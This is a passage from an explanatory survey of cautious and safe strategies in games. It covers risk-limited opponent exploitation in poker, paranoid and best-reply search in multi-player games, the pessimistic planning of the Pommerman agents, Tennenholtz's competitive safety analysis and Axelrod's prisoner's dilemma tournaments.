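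Safe Exploitation Search uses the model only to estimate what the opponent holds on entering the subgame, and assumes ideal play from then on. Liu and colleagues compared it with a version that also used the model's predictions of later play, giving both a slightly inaccurate model of a fairly strong poker opponent. The figures are on the paper's scale, and the weight is α for Safe Exploitation Search and the corresponding setting for the other version.

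| Weight on exploitation | Safe Exploitation Search: winnings | Its exploitability | Trusting later play too: winnings | Its exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.15 | 29.43 | 5.15 | 29.43 |
| 0.3 | 6.21 | 28.06 | 1.63 | 34.75 |
| 0.7 | 6.00 | 41.95 | −27.22 | 134.37 |
| 1.0 | 3.30 | 55.10 | −88.94 | 981.47 |

With a small exploitation weight of 0.3, Safe Exploitation Search won more than with no exploitation and was slightly less exploitable. At the same weight, the version that trusted the model throughout was worse than no exploitation.

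Liu and colleagues prove an upper limit on how exploitable their agent can become, but that limit can be higher than the blueprint's own exploitability. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* sets the limit at the blueprint's exploitability, a condition called *adaptation safety*. This condition applies to each strategy the agent plays, while Jeary and Turrini's prime-safety covers only the total for a match.

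The paper illustrates the idea with rock-paper-scissors. A blueprint plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so an opponent who always plays scissors wins 1/4 per round. If the agent notices and switches to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, it wins 1/4 per round from the same opponent. The new strategy is as exploitable as the old one, because an opponent who always plays paper would win 1/4 per round against it.

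The paper's search method, OX-Search, keeps the first part of Liu and colleagues' formula and replaces the second with a hard rule that the opponent must not be able to win more with any hand than it could against the blueprint. This protects against deceptive opponents, who play badly on purpose until the agent adapts and then exploit the adaptation. In experiments on Leduc and a larger poker game, OX-Search was less exploitable than the blueprint, even when the agent's estimate of the opponent's hands was badly wrong. It also did better than Safe Exploitation Search when the opponent had moved closer to equilibrium than the model assumed.

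Like prime-safety, this condition allows very risky play if the blueprint is weak. If the blueprint is an exact equilibrium strategy, its exploitability is zero and the agent can play only maximin strategies.

### A budget that the agent checks before it plays

Li and Huang let the user set the risk limit directly, in chips per hand. Their agent repeats four steps during a match.

- **Detection.** The agent sorts the opponent's decisions into 12 groups, such as holding a king and facing a raise, and counts how often the opponent makes each move. It reports a mistake only when it is statistically confident that a frequency is more than 10 percentage points from equilibrium. The chance of even one false alarm in a match is at most 5 per cent under the method's statistical assumptions.
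- **Restricted solve.** The agent builds a model that contains only the confirmed mistakes, at the smallest size the evidence allows. If equilibrium play raises 20 per cent of the time and the evidence puts the opponent between 40 and 60 per cent, the model assumes 40. The agent then computes a data-biased response at one of seven settings of *p*, from 0 to 0.9.
- **Certificate.** The agent works out how much an ideal opponent could win against the complete new strategy. In Leduc this takes three thousandths of a second, while the restricted solve takes 6.6 seconds.
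- **Budget.** The agent plays the new strategy only if the certificate is within the budget. If it is, the agent tries a higher *p*, up to two steps at a time. If not, it goes back to a lower one.

The agent never uses the opponent model to compute the certificate, so a wrong model can reduce its profit but cannot make it break the limit. The guarantee is weaker than strict safe exploitation because the allowance resets every hand. With a budget of 0.15 chips per hand, an ideal opponent could in principle win 120 chips over 800 hands. The certificate also has a small error because its reference value is approximate.

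Li and Huang tested the method in Leduc against 24 weak opponents, playing ten 800-hand matches against each. Half the opponents played an equilibrium strategy except for one or two blunders, such as folding the best possible hand. The other half deviated slightly from equilibrium everywhere. The table shows average winnings per hand above the value of the game in the last fifth of each match.

| Agent | Average winnings (chips per hand) | Opponents it clearly profited from | Most an ideal opponent could win per hand |
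|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play | 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| Tests for weaknesses, then plays a full best response | 0.034 | 11 | not certified |
| Data-biased response with *p* fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's method, budget 0.15 | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |
| Half equilibrium play, half best response to the model | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| Perfect exploiter | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |

With the budget, the agent won 18 per cent of what a perfect exploiter would have won. The half-and-half mix won slightly more, but it was more than 13 times as exploitable as the budget allowed. The agent that tested for weaknesses lost to three opponents because it kept losing on its tests and never gathered enough evidence to act against them.

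The fixed setting of *p* = 0.5 did nearly as well as the budgeted method. It also stayed within the limit without checking, though nothing guaranteed that it would. In a smaller test with six opponents, *p* = 0.7 led to an exploitability of 0.248.

Against the same six opponents, the agent won 0.108 chips per hand at its most cautious setting, where it could lose at most 0.026. It won 0.160 with a risk budget of 0.15, and 0.234 with a budget of 0.30, of which it used 0.254. The agent therefore won about four chips per chip risked at the most cautious setting, but well under one more chip for each additional chip risked.

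### What happens when the opponent sets a trap

Li and Huang also tested the agent against three opponents that changed their play. One began with obvious mistakes and, once the agent had adapted, switched to the best response to the agent's new strategy. Against this opponent, the agent lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand, while the same system without a budget lost 1.25. Over 800 hands, the losses would total about 7 chips with the budget and 1,000 without it.

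Another opponent always knew the agent's strategy and played a best response to it. In the worst hand the budgeted agent lost 0.0633 on average, exactly as much as its certificate allowed. Without the budget it lost 1.79 per hand. The third opponent played an equilibrium strategy for 400 hands and then began to make mistakes. By then the agent had seen so much sound play that it noticed the mistakes too late. It kept to equilibrium play, so it earned nothing but was never at risk.

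In these tests the certificates never exceeded 0.069, less than half the budget. A trap that led the agent to use the whole budget could cost more than 0.009 per hand, but no more than the limit of 0.15.

### Why small mistakes take thousands of hands to confirm

The agent made most of its money from opponents' blunders. At first it departed from equilibrium play against only two of the twelve opponents whose mistakes were small and spread out.

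Suppose an opponent should make a certain move 10 per cent of the time but makes it 28 per cent of the time, a difference of 18 percentage points. The agent has to allow for luck in the frequency it observes. By Li and Huang's formula, the margin of error is about 23 points after 100 observations and 7 points after 1,000. Because the agent ignores differences of up to 10 points, it can act only when the margin of error falls below 8 points, which takes nearly 900 observations. A match of 800 hands gives only 40 to 155 observations for each group of decisions.

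The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes about four times as many hands. It is also wider than in an ordinary opinion poll, because the agent tracks 30 frequencies at once and checks them repeatedly. Without the extra width, the agent would eventually mistake a lucky run for a weakness in its opponent.

Li and Huang lengthened the matches and used a detector better suited to long ones. The agent adapted to one of the twelve subtle opponents after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. Two of its late adaptations lost money, about 0.002 chips per hand each. In a version of Leduc with five ranks of card instead of three, the agent adapted to none, one and four of twelve opponents at the same three points. Even in the longest matches it won only 0.007 chips per hand, while a best response would have won 0.38.

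A large mistake can be just as hard to confirm if it seldom comes up. Three of the opponents in the five-rank game blundered only in a rare situation. A best response would have won at least 1.30 chips per hand from each of them, but the agent won nothing because it didn't see that situation often enough in 800 hands to confirm the mistake.

The agent could steer the game towards such situations to learn more, but that may be risky. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* measures how much of the opponent's behaviour hidden by folded cards an agent can observe without falling below its floor.

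Li and Huang's certificate requires computing an exact best response to the agent's whole strategy, which is feasible only in small games. They want to extend it to full-size poker with approximate best responses. An approximate calculation can miss the opponent's strongest reply, so the guarantee would hold only if the calculation never underestimated the possible loss.

### When to spend the budget

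An agent that uses up its allowance on the first small weakness it finds may have nothing left when a bigger one appears. Li and Huang's agent avoids this problem because its allowance renews every hand. In *SafeAdapt-Poker*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give their agent one allowance for a whole session, with no refills.

Their budget measures how far the agent's move probabilities stray from those of a fixed near-equilibrium strategy, which they call the *anchor*, rather than measuring possible losses directly. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. If the total distance over a session is at most *B*, and the agent can win or lose at most *U* in the session, then its expected result is within *U*√(2*B*) of what the anchor would have earned. This limit is loose, since a total distance of only 0.02 allows a difference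 of up to a fifth of *U*.

At each decision, the agent estimates the risk of each departure from the anchor and rejects those that are too risky. For the rest, it estimates the immediate gain and subtracts the future profit it would lose by having less budget left. It then chooses the departure with the largest remainder, or plays the anchor's strategy if none is worthwhile. If the opponent's recent play looks very different from its earlier play, the agent goes back to the anchor.

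Hu and colleagues tested the timing in sessions that offered many small opportunities early and a few large ones later. All methods had the same total budget.

| Method | Share of budget spent before the large opportunities | Share of large opportunities it could still afford | Gain over the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit on each departure | 48% | 42% | 0.0387 |
| Weighs risk but not future opportunities | 33% | 63% | 0.0593 |
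| Weighs both | 22% | 78% | 0.0698 |
| Ideal allocation, computed afterwards | 13% | 90% | 0.0837 |

They also compared their method on Leduc with the others in this section. Gains and losses are relative to the anchor, and the worst opponent is the worst among those tested.

| Method | Gain against weak opponents | Result against the worst opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 0 | 0 | 0.0163 |
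| Full best response to the model | 0.1102 | −0.1846 | 0.1564 |
| Restricted Nash response | 0.0412 | −0.0417 | 0.0576 |
| Data-biased response | 0.0493 | −0.0539 | 0.0642 |
| Safe Exploitation Search | 0.0558 | −0.0346 | 0.0473 |
| OX-Search | 0.0593 | −0.0298 | 0.0414 |
| SafeAdapt-Poker | 0.0718 | −0.0126 | 0.0264 |

The restricted Nash response comes last among the cautious methods, although Johanson and colleagues proved that nothing beats it at the same exploitability. Their proof covers winnings against the opponent model, while this test measured winnings against real opponents after limited observation. The ranking therefore depends largely on how well each method estimates its opponent and when it stops relying on the estimate. OX-Search was more than twice as exploitable as the anchor in this test. Its theorem rules this out if the anchor is its blueprint and the search is exact,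 so the tested version probably used approximations.

Methods that rely on past play struggled most against opponents that baited the agent and then switched strategy. After the switch, SafeAdapt-Poker took about 12 hands to become profitable again, compared with 22 for OX-Search and 42 for a method that only counted the opponent's moves. When Hu and colleagues varied the risk budget, an agent with a very small budget gained 0.0258 against weak opponents and lost 0.0047 to a worst-case opponent. With a large budget, it gained 0.0754 and lost 0.0196. Removing the limit raised the gain by only another 38 per cent, to 0.1037, but increased the loss almost fivefold, to 0.0915.

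## What changes when there are more than two players?

With a third player, equilibrium play loses the guarantee it has in two-player zero-sum games, even when the payoffs still add up to zero.

### The odd-one-out game

Three players each pick 0 or 1 at the same time. If one player's number differs from the other two players' numbers, that player wins 2 and the others lose 1 each. If all three numbers match, nobody wins or loses.

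All three players tossing a fair coin is an equilibrium. Half the time, the other two players match, and the agent has an even chance of being the odd one out, so it averages 1. The other half of the time they differ, so the agent has to match one of them and loses 1. Its overall average is 0. Against two coin-tossers, choosing either number gives the same average, so no player gains by changing strategy alone.

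Now suppose the two opponents agree that one will always pick 0 and the other always 1. The agent loses 1 in every round, whatever it does, and the opponents share the profit.

Two opponents can cause such losses without any agreement. If they match with probability *m*, a coin-tossing agent averages 2*m* − 1 per round. When one of them also tosses a coin, *m* is 1/2 and the agent breaks even. But if one picks 0 in 70 per cent of rounds and the other picks 1 in 70 per cent, they match 42 per cent of the time and the agent loses 0.16 per round on average. If both pick the same number in 70 per cent of rounds, the agent gains 0.16.

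The opponents' agreement is also a Nash equilibrium, since neither opponent gains by breaking it alone and the agent cannot do better than −1. One equilibrium gives the agent 0 and another gives it −1, so the game has no single value. Cohen-Solal (2026), in *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games*, lists the minimax theorem among the properties that fail when a third player is added.

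The agent's security level is −1, the lowest payoff in the game. Every strategy attains it, so every strategy is a maximin strategy, and an agent that plans for the worst has no reason to prefer one move to another. This is true even if each opponent has picked 0 in 90% of past rounds. If they continue to do so, picking 1 earns 1.44 per round on average, while picking 0 loses 0.16.

### Three ways to search

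When players take turns and hide nothing, a planner can still search a tree of moves, but it has to assume something about what the others will do. In a small three-player example from Schadd and Winands's *Best-Reply Search for Multi-Player Games*, player 1 chooses between moves A and B, and player 2 then chooses between two replies.

| Move and reply | Player 1's score | Player 2's score | Player 3's score | Player 1's score minus the others' |
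|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first reply | 6 | 2 | 6 | −2 |
| A, second reply | 4 | 1 | 6 | −3 |
| B, first reply | 7 | 2 | 9 | −4 |
| B, second reply | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The oldest method, *max^n*, assumes that each player maximises its own score. Korf (1991), in *Multi-player Alpha-beta Pruning*, credits it to Luckhardt and Irani. Under this method, an arbitrary rule for breaking ties can decide the move. Suppose player 1 chooses between A and B, and player 2 then chooses between two replies. After A, player 2 prefers the first reply, so A is worth 6 to player 1. After B, player 2 gets 2 from either reply. If the planner assumes the first reply, B is worth 7 and player 1 chooses it. If the planner breaks ties against player 1, B is worth 5 and player 1 chooses A.

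*Paranoid search* uses the paranoid assumption that all the other players act together against the planner. Schadd and Winands score each position by the last column, which the opponents try to make as low as possible. A is then worth −3. The first reply to B scores −4, so B is worth at most −4, and the planner can reject it without checking the second reply. Skipping branches that cannot affect the choice is called *alpha-beta pruning*, and two-player chess programs depend on it. Max^n allows much less pruning, because a position that is good for player 2 may also be good for player 1.

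With *b* moves per turn and *n* players, max^n without pruning examines about *b*^*d* positions to look *d* moves ahead, counting each player's move separately. Paranoid search examines about *b*^(*d*(*n* − 1)/*n*) if it tries the best moves first. With 20 moves per turn, three players and a depth of six, that is 160,000 positions instead of 64 million. For the same number of positions, paranoid search can look up to 50% further ahead with three players, 33% with four and 20% with six. In *On Pruning Techniques for Multi-Player Games*, Sturtevant and Korf (2000) found that paranoid search examined a third as many positions as max^n with improved pruning in Sergeant Major, a three-player card game.

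Schadd and Winands proposed a compromise, *best-reply search*. After the planner's move, only the opponent whose reply hurts the planner most gets to move, and the rest pass. The planner therefore moves at every second step of the search. In a six-player game searched five steps deep, best-reply search covers three of the planner's turns, while paranoid search covers only the current one.

The drawback is that passing may be against the rules, so the search can examine positions that could never occur. In Hearts, passing would leave players with different numbers of cards, which makes the method unusable. A later version, BRS+, avoids illegal positions by having the other opponents make plausible moves instead of passing.

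### Which assumption wins more games?

Nijssen and Winands, in *An Overview of Search Techniques in Multi-Player Games*, played the three methods against one another in four board games. Players race their pieces across the board in Chinese checkers, capture stacks of pieces in Focus, and compete for space with tiles in Blokus. Rolit is Othello for up to four players. The table shows the share of about 1,050 games that each method won with five seconds per move, with its average search depth in brackets.

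| Game | Players | Max^n | Paranoid | Best-reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese checkers | 3 | 0.0% (4.2) | 25.9% (5.6) | 74.1% (6.6) |
| Chinese checkers | 4 | 3.9% (4.2) | 19.3% (5.4) | 76.8% (5.7) |
| Chinese checkers | 6 | 24.2% (4.2) | 11.2% (4.6) | 64.7% (5.1) |
| Focus | 3 | 3.6% (4.6) | 31.0% (5.2) | 65.4% (5.8) |
| Focus | 4 | 7.3% (4.3) | 28.9% (5.2) | 63.8% (5.2) |
| Rolit | 3 | 0.3% (6.0) | 66.5% (9.0) | 33.2% (8.6) |
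| Rolit | 4 | 11.1% (6.0) | 40.7% (7.9) | 48.2% (7.7) |
| Blokus | 4 | 11.8% (2.8) | 20.8% (3.4) | 67.3% (4.0) |

Paranoid search beat max^n in every case except six-player Chinese checkers, where pruning let it search less than half a move deeper. The depths for best-reply search are not strictly comparable with those of the other two, because its steps leave out the players who pass.

These results mix two effects, because the paranoid planner both assumes something different about its opponents and searches further ahead. To separate them, Nijssen and Winands put the same three assumptions into Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves by playing out many simulated games and does not use alpha-beta pruning. All three versions completed nearly the same number of simulated games in five seconds.

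| Game | Players | Max^n | Paranoid | Best-reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese checkers | 3 | 54.2% | 19.0% | 26.8% |
| Chinese checkers | 6 | 63.6% | 18.9% | 17.5% |
| Focus | 4 | 41.6% | 28.3% | 30.1% |
| Rolit | 3 | 67.3% | 16.6% | 16.1% |
| Blokus | 4 | 33.0% | 34.5% | 32.6% |

Without the extra depth, max^n won most often in every game except Blokus, where the three methods won about equally often. More time also made the paranoid version weaker. In three-player Chinese checkers, its share of wins fell from 35.5 per cent at a quarter of a second per move to 19.0 per cent at five seconds.

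A likely reason, according to Schadd and Winands, is that the planner's position generally looks worse the deeper a paranoid search goes. They cite a complete analysis of three-player Rolit on a 6-by-6 board. If the other two players cooperate against them, the first and second players cannot score any points, and the third scores one only because it places the last piece. A paranoid planner that could search this game to the end would be unable to tell good moves from bad ones, like the agent in the odd-one-out game.

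Results are more mixed when both methods search to the same depth. In three-player Chinese checkers with a search four moves deep, paranoid search still won 56.5 per cent of games against max^n, so its assumption seems to help a little. In three-player Abalone, where players push one another's marbles off the board, max^n won 58 per cent at that depth. When each method could instead examine 500,000 positions per move, paranoid search searched 4.8 moves deep, compared with 4.0 for max^n, and won 63 per cent. In Hearts, paranoid search did better until improved pruning let max^n search deeper and overtake it.

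Cohen-Solal ran the largest recent comparison, using eight games and neural networks trained to evaluate positions. Each method played thousands of matches of each game against max^n opponents, scoring 100 for a win, 0 for a draw and −100 for a loss. A player no better than its opponents scores about −33 with three players and −50 with four. At ten seconds per move, max^n averaged −32.7, BRS+ −32.6 and paranoid search −33.5.

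Although the overall scores are nearly tied, results differ widely between games. In a four-player version of Othello, paranoid search scored −81 and max^n −48, while in Blokus paranoid search scored −37 and max^n −47. With only one second per move, max^n did better on average than the other two. Cohen-Solal attributes this to pruning mattering less in short searches, so the extra depth no longer makes up for paranoid search's false assumption.

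A new version of max^n did best overall, averaging −16.5. It keeps extending the line that currently looks best, rather than searching every line to the same depth, and finally plays the move it has selected most often. It was best or tied for best in all eight games except Blokus, where paranoid search beat it. Much of paranoid search's advantage in the older experiments therefore came from efficient searching, which a planner can also get in other ways.

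### Changing the assumption during the game

The risk that the others will gang up on the planner depends on the state of the game. In a game with a single winner, the players who are behind have good reason to attack a player who is far ahead, even if doing so hurts their own position. Zuckerman, Felner and Kraus (2009) designed a planner called MP-Mix to take this into account in *Mixing Search Strategies for Multi-Player Games*. Before each move, MP-Mix estimates every player's score and measures the gap between the top two.

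- If the planner leads by at least a set margin, it uses paranoid search.
- If somebody else leads by at least a set margin, it plays to lower the leader's score and assumes that the others are maximising their own.
- Otherwise, it uses max^n.

The researchers tested MP-Mix in Hearts, where the player with the fewest penalty points wins. Each program took one seat against three max^n players in 500 tournaments, with a limit of 50,000 positions per move.

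| Program in the fourth seat | Tournaments won |
|---|---|
| MP-Mix | 32% |
| MP-Mix without the attack on leaders | 28% |
| Max^n | 23% |
| Paranoid search | just over 20% |
| MP-Mix without the defence when leading | 16% |

Four equal players would win 25 per cent each, and luck can easily shift a result by two or three percentage points, so the gap between the top two rows may be due to chance. The attacking player did badly because it spent points on holding back the leader, while the two players who did nothing shared the benefit.

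In Risk, a board game of territorial conquest, MP-Mix had a larger advantage. Each game had six players, two of each type. Over 750 games, the MP-Mix pair won 43 per cent, the paranoid pair 30 per cent and the max^n pair 27 per cent.

Zuckerman and colleagues attribute the difference to how much players can affect one another. They estimated the share of positions in which a player's choice of move changes the evaluation of some opponent. It was more than 80 per cent in Risk and at most 40 per cent in Hearts. In bingo it would be zero, so players would have no reason to plan against a coalition. The researchers expect MP-Mix to help most where this share is high, though two games are weak evidence for a general rule.

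### Pessimism as a shortcut: Pommerman

In the games discussed so far, the paranoid assumption helped mainly by reducing the computation needed for search. *Real-time tree search with pessimistic scenarios* (Osogami and Takahashi, 2019) uses an even harsher assumption for the same purpose in Pommerman, a video game in which two teams of two try to blow each other up with bombs on an 11-by-11 board.

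In Pommerman, four players move at once and each chooses from six actions, so there can be 1,296 combinations per step. Each player has 100 milliseconds to choose. A bomb explodes after ten steps, and a planner that looks less far ahead can walk into the blast. Searching every combination for ten steps would mean about 10^31 sequences. The team that came second in the 2018 competition wrote its program in C++ with many engineering tricks and still searched only two steps ahead on average.

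Osogami and Takahashi's agents search one step fully, then follow a single imagined future for at least ten more steps. In that future, the other players take several actions at once, so copies of each player spread over the squares it could reach. This is worse than anything that could really happen, because a real player can occupy only one square at a time. The calculation is fast because the agents examine only one such future.

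The agent then measures how much room for survival it would have in that future, for example by counting the safe squares at each step. It does the same for its teammate and its opponents, and prefers actions that leave its own team a lot of room and the opponents little. The imagined future isn't a strict worst case, because it leaves out the possibility that another player will kick a bomb.

Agents built this way came first and third in the competition, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2018. Because the contest had few matches, the researchers later ran 1,000 between each pair of the top five teams. The winning agent beat the second-placed one 490 times, lost 139 and tied 371. The third-placed agent beat the same opponent 492 times and lost 403. Against the two teams that had used reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic agents together lost 22 of 4,000 matches.

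These matches compare whole programs, so they can't show how much the pessimism contributed. To measure that, the researchers changed only the number of steps for which the other players spread out in the third-placed agent's imagined future. Each version played 1,000 matches against the version with no spreading.

| Steps of spreading | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.9% | not given | not given |
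| 3 | 77.8% | 5.1% | 17.1% |
| 4 | 73.1% | 4.2% | 22.7% |

Three steps of pessimism more than doubled the win rate. A fourth step prevented a few more losses but turned more wins into ties. The researchers had chosen three by having versions of the agent play each other, and they note that the best number of steps depends on the agent's other settings.

### Pluribus: winning without a guarantee

Six-player poker has hidden cards and several opponents, so an equilibrium strategy would offer no protection even if someone could compute one exactly. Still, Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* describes Pluribus, a program that beat leading professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019.

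Pluribus developed its strategy by playing against copies of itself, and it searches ahead during a hand. Like Libratus, it does not model its opponents. Brown and Sandholm point out that modeling opponents risks being exploited in turn, and that existing methods need too many hands to learn an opponent's habits.

In one experiment, 13 professionals took turns playing against Pluribus, five at a time, for 10,000 hands. Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* calls a very high rate. In the other, according to Carnegie Mellon University, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of the program. They lost an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and Ferguson lost 25.

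Two features of poker probably help explain why the missing guarantee did so little harm. The rules forbid players to cooperate, so an alliance like the one in the odd-one-out game would be cheating. Most players also fold early, often leaving only two in the hand. The rest of the hand then resembles the two-player game, where equilibrium play does protect a player.

The matches tested Pluribus against strong players who were each trying to win for themselves, so they did not measure how much two professionals could win from it by secretly working together. The usual measure, exploitability, is also unavailable, because a six-player game need not have a single value.

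## Is it wise to assume the worst when the others are not enemies?

Most people and programs an agent meets are not trying to make it lose. For example, when two companies send messages over the same network, each wants its own to arrive and doesn't care about the other's. How much an agent loses by assuming the worst in such cases depends on the game, and in some games it loses nothing.

### Aumann's game

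In 1985 the game theorist Robert Aumann described a game in which players lose nothing by being cautious, even though their interests partly coincide. Tennenholtz started from this game in his work on safe strategies. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| Bottom | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

No pair of fixed moves is stable. If the row player settles on Top, the column player wants Left. The row player then wants Bottom, so the column player wants Right, and the row player wants Top again. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each move half the time and average 3.

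Suppose the row player looks only at its own payoffs and plans for the worst. If it plays Top with probability *p*, it averages 6 − 4*p* against Left and 4*p* against Right. Both averages equal 3 at *p* = 3/4, so the maximin strategy guarantees the same average payoff as the equilibrium.

The equilibrium strategy offers no such guarantee. A row player who chooses each move half the time averages 4 against Left but only 2 against Right. The column player also has no reason to avoid Right, because either column move averages 3 against an even mix.

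Playing cautiously is not stable in this game, though. A column player who knows that the row player is using the maximin strategy will always play Left and average 4.5. The row player still gets 3 but could get 6 by switching to Bottom.

### When caution matches an equilibrium

Tennenholtz proved that the result in Aumann's game holds more generally. His theorem covers games with two players and two moves each, where neither player has a move that is at least as good as its other move in every case, and a player's two moves never give it the same payoff against the same reply. If a player's maximin strategy in such a game mixes both moves, the player's security level equals its payoff in the mixed equilibrium.

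The reason is that the column player ends up with the same probabilities whether it is hostile or not. In a mixed equilibrium, its probabilities must make the row player's two moves equally good, since otherwise the row player would drop one of them. A hostile column player who mixes also makes the two moves equally good, because that is how it holds the row player down. The calculation uses only the row player's payoffs, so it has the same answer in both cases. If those payoffs are *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the row player averages

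(*ad* − *bc*) / (*a* − *b* − *c* + *d*)

This is Shapley and Snow's formula for zero-sum games again. In Aumann's game it gives −24 / −8 = 3.

The theorem doesn't cover games in which the maximin strategy is a single move. Tennenholtz gives this example:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 100, 100 | 40, 210 |
| Bottom | 60, 200 | 50, 90 |

A hostile column player would always play Right, which gives the row player less than Left in both rows. The most the row player can guarantee itself is therefore 50, by always playing Bottom. If the column player instead cares about its own payoffs, then in the only equilibrium it plays Left one time in five, the row player chooses each move half the time, and the row player averages 52.

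The guarantee is 2 lower than the equilibrium payoff, or about 4 per cent. But a row player who uses the equilibrium mix averages only 45 if the column player always plays Right, so it risks getting 5 less than the guarantee to gain 2 more. The cautious row player may even do better than the equilibrium payoff, because the column player's best reply to Bottom is Left, which gives the row player 60.

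A more serious objection is that a game can have several equilibria, and a cautious strategy may do only as well as the worst of them. Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* describes two users who each choose between a fast and a slow line. A user alone on the fast line gets 6, a user alone on the slow line gets 4, and two users on the same line each get half. The maximin strategy takes the fast line two times in five and guarantees 3.6 on average. The mixed equilibrium also gives each user 3.6 on average. But it is also an equilibrium for the users to take different lines, and then one gets 6 and the other gets 4, both more than 3.6. The coin-tossing driver on the road without traffic rules likewise does only as well as in the mixed equilibrium.

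A trusted third party can remove the conflict between caution and cooperation. Suppose it promises the first user 10 extra if both take the fast line, and the second user 10 extra if both take the slow line. The first user now does better on the fast line and the second on the slow line, whatever the other does. They therefore take different lines, and the third party pays nothing. The promises also raise the first user's security level from 3.6 to 6 and the second's to 4, so even users who plan for the worst reach the good outcome, provided they believe the promises.

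### How much of the equilibrium payoff can an agent guarantee?

Tennenholtz evaluates a cautious strategy by comparing the payoff it guarantees with the agent's equilibrium payoff. He calls a strategy *C-competitive* if, as the number of players grows, the agent's lowest equilibrium payoff is at most *C* times the payoff that the strategy guarantees. If *C* is close to 1, the agent gives up little by not relying on the others to be rational.

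His main example extends the network to many users. About 300 users share a fast line that carries 600 units and a slow line that carries 300, and the users on each line divide its capacity equally. In equilibrium, 200 take the fast line and 100 the slow one, and each user gets 3 units.

The cautious user takes the fast line one time in three. Because the fast line pays more, using it less often evens out the user's exposure to the two lines. The user does worst when the others split evenly. The fast line then pays about 4 and the slow line about 2, for an average of 2.67, or 8/9 of the equilibrium payoff. With any other split, the user gains more from the emptier line than it loses on the crowded one. A user who always takes the fast line could end up sharing it with everybody and get 2.

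This is the case behind Tennenholtz's bound of 9/8 for two lines when the slow one is at least half as fast as the other. The loss falls to zero as the speeds get closer. If the slow line can have any speed, the bound is 4/3, the worst case being a slow line exactly a third as fast. When the slow line is less than a third as fast, the agent should always take the fast one, and otherwise it should mix as before. With more than two lines, the agent can keep *C* down to the ratio of the average speed to the lowest speed.

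Tennenholtz also studied first-price auctions, in which bidders submit secret bids and the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Each bidder knows its own value for the item but knows only that the others' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In equilibrium with two bidders, each bids half its value. A bidder with a value of 0.8 bids 0.4, wins 80 per cent of the time and makes an average profit of 0.32. In the worst case, the opponent bids its full value, and the same bid wins only 40 per cent of the time and averages 0.16. The equilibrium profit is twice the worst-case profit with two bidders and about 2.6 times with ten, and the ratio approaches *e*, about 2.72, as the number of bidders grows.

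A bidder loses nothing by being cautious in this auction, because the bid that does best in the worst case is also the equilibrium bid. The factor *e* measures how much aggressive rivals can hurt a bidder who makes that bid. It is finite only because Tennenholtz assumes that nobody bids more than the item is worth to them. If rivals could always bid 1, a bidder could not guarantee a positive payoff.

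Some games have no useful competitive strategy. Tennenholtz reports that in auctions for advertising positions on web pages, the competitive ratio grows roughly in proportion to the number of bidders when they all know one another's values. When each bidder knows only its own value, the ratio stays near 2 or *e*, depending on how quickly clicks fall off from one position to the next. Where no good guarantee exists, he suggests predicting what the others will do and responding to that, which again risks relying on a wrong model of them.

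Competitive analysis compares the payoff a strategy guarantees with the agent's lowest equilibrium payoff. It leaves out better equilibria and non-equilibrium outcomes that everybody would prefer. Tennenholtz also set aside repeated play and mediators, which often make the better outcomes reachable. A strategy can therefore get a perfect score of 1 in a game where caution leaves everybody much worse off than necessary.

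### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting guarantees at least 1, while cooperating can yield 0, so the maximin move is to defect. Two cautious players therefore get 1 each, though they would have gotten 3 each by cooperating.

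In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whether the other player cooperates or defects. A greedy player and a cautious one therefore both defect, so caution doesn't explain the outcome. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and defection gets a perfect score under competitive analysis.

When the players meet repeatedly, caution can work against a player's self-interest, because defecting now may lose the other player's cooperation later. The best-known alternative to constant defection is *tit for tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The table below shows the totals over 200 rounds.

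| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat against tit for tat | 600 | 600 |
| Tit for tat against constant defection | 199 | 204 |
| Constant defection against constant defection | 200 | 200 |

Constant defection guarantees 200, which is the security level for the match. Tit for tat guarantees 199. It gets 0 the first time the other player defects, but to make it get 0 again, the other player must first cooperate while tit for tat is defecting, which gives tit for tat 5. Which strategy earns more depends on the opponent. Against a tit-for-tat player, tit for tat earns 600 and constant defection earns 204. Against a player who always cooperates, constant defection earns 1,000 and tit for tat earns 600.

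### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, each match in the first tournament lasted 200 rounds, and Axelrod ran the tournament five times to make the scores more reliable. Tit for tat won against 13 other entries. It won again in the second tournament, which had 63 entries and whose entrants did not know how long a match would last.

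Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving programs running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat averaged 2.878 points per round, close to the 3 points each player gets when both always cooperate. Otto Borufsen's program, a more elaborate variant of tit for tat, came second with 2.861.

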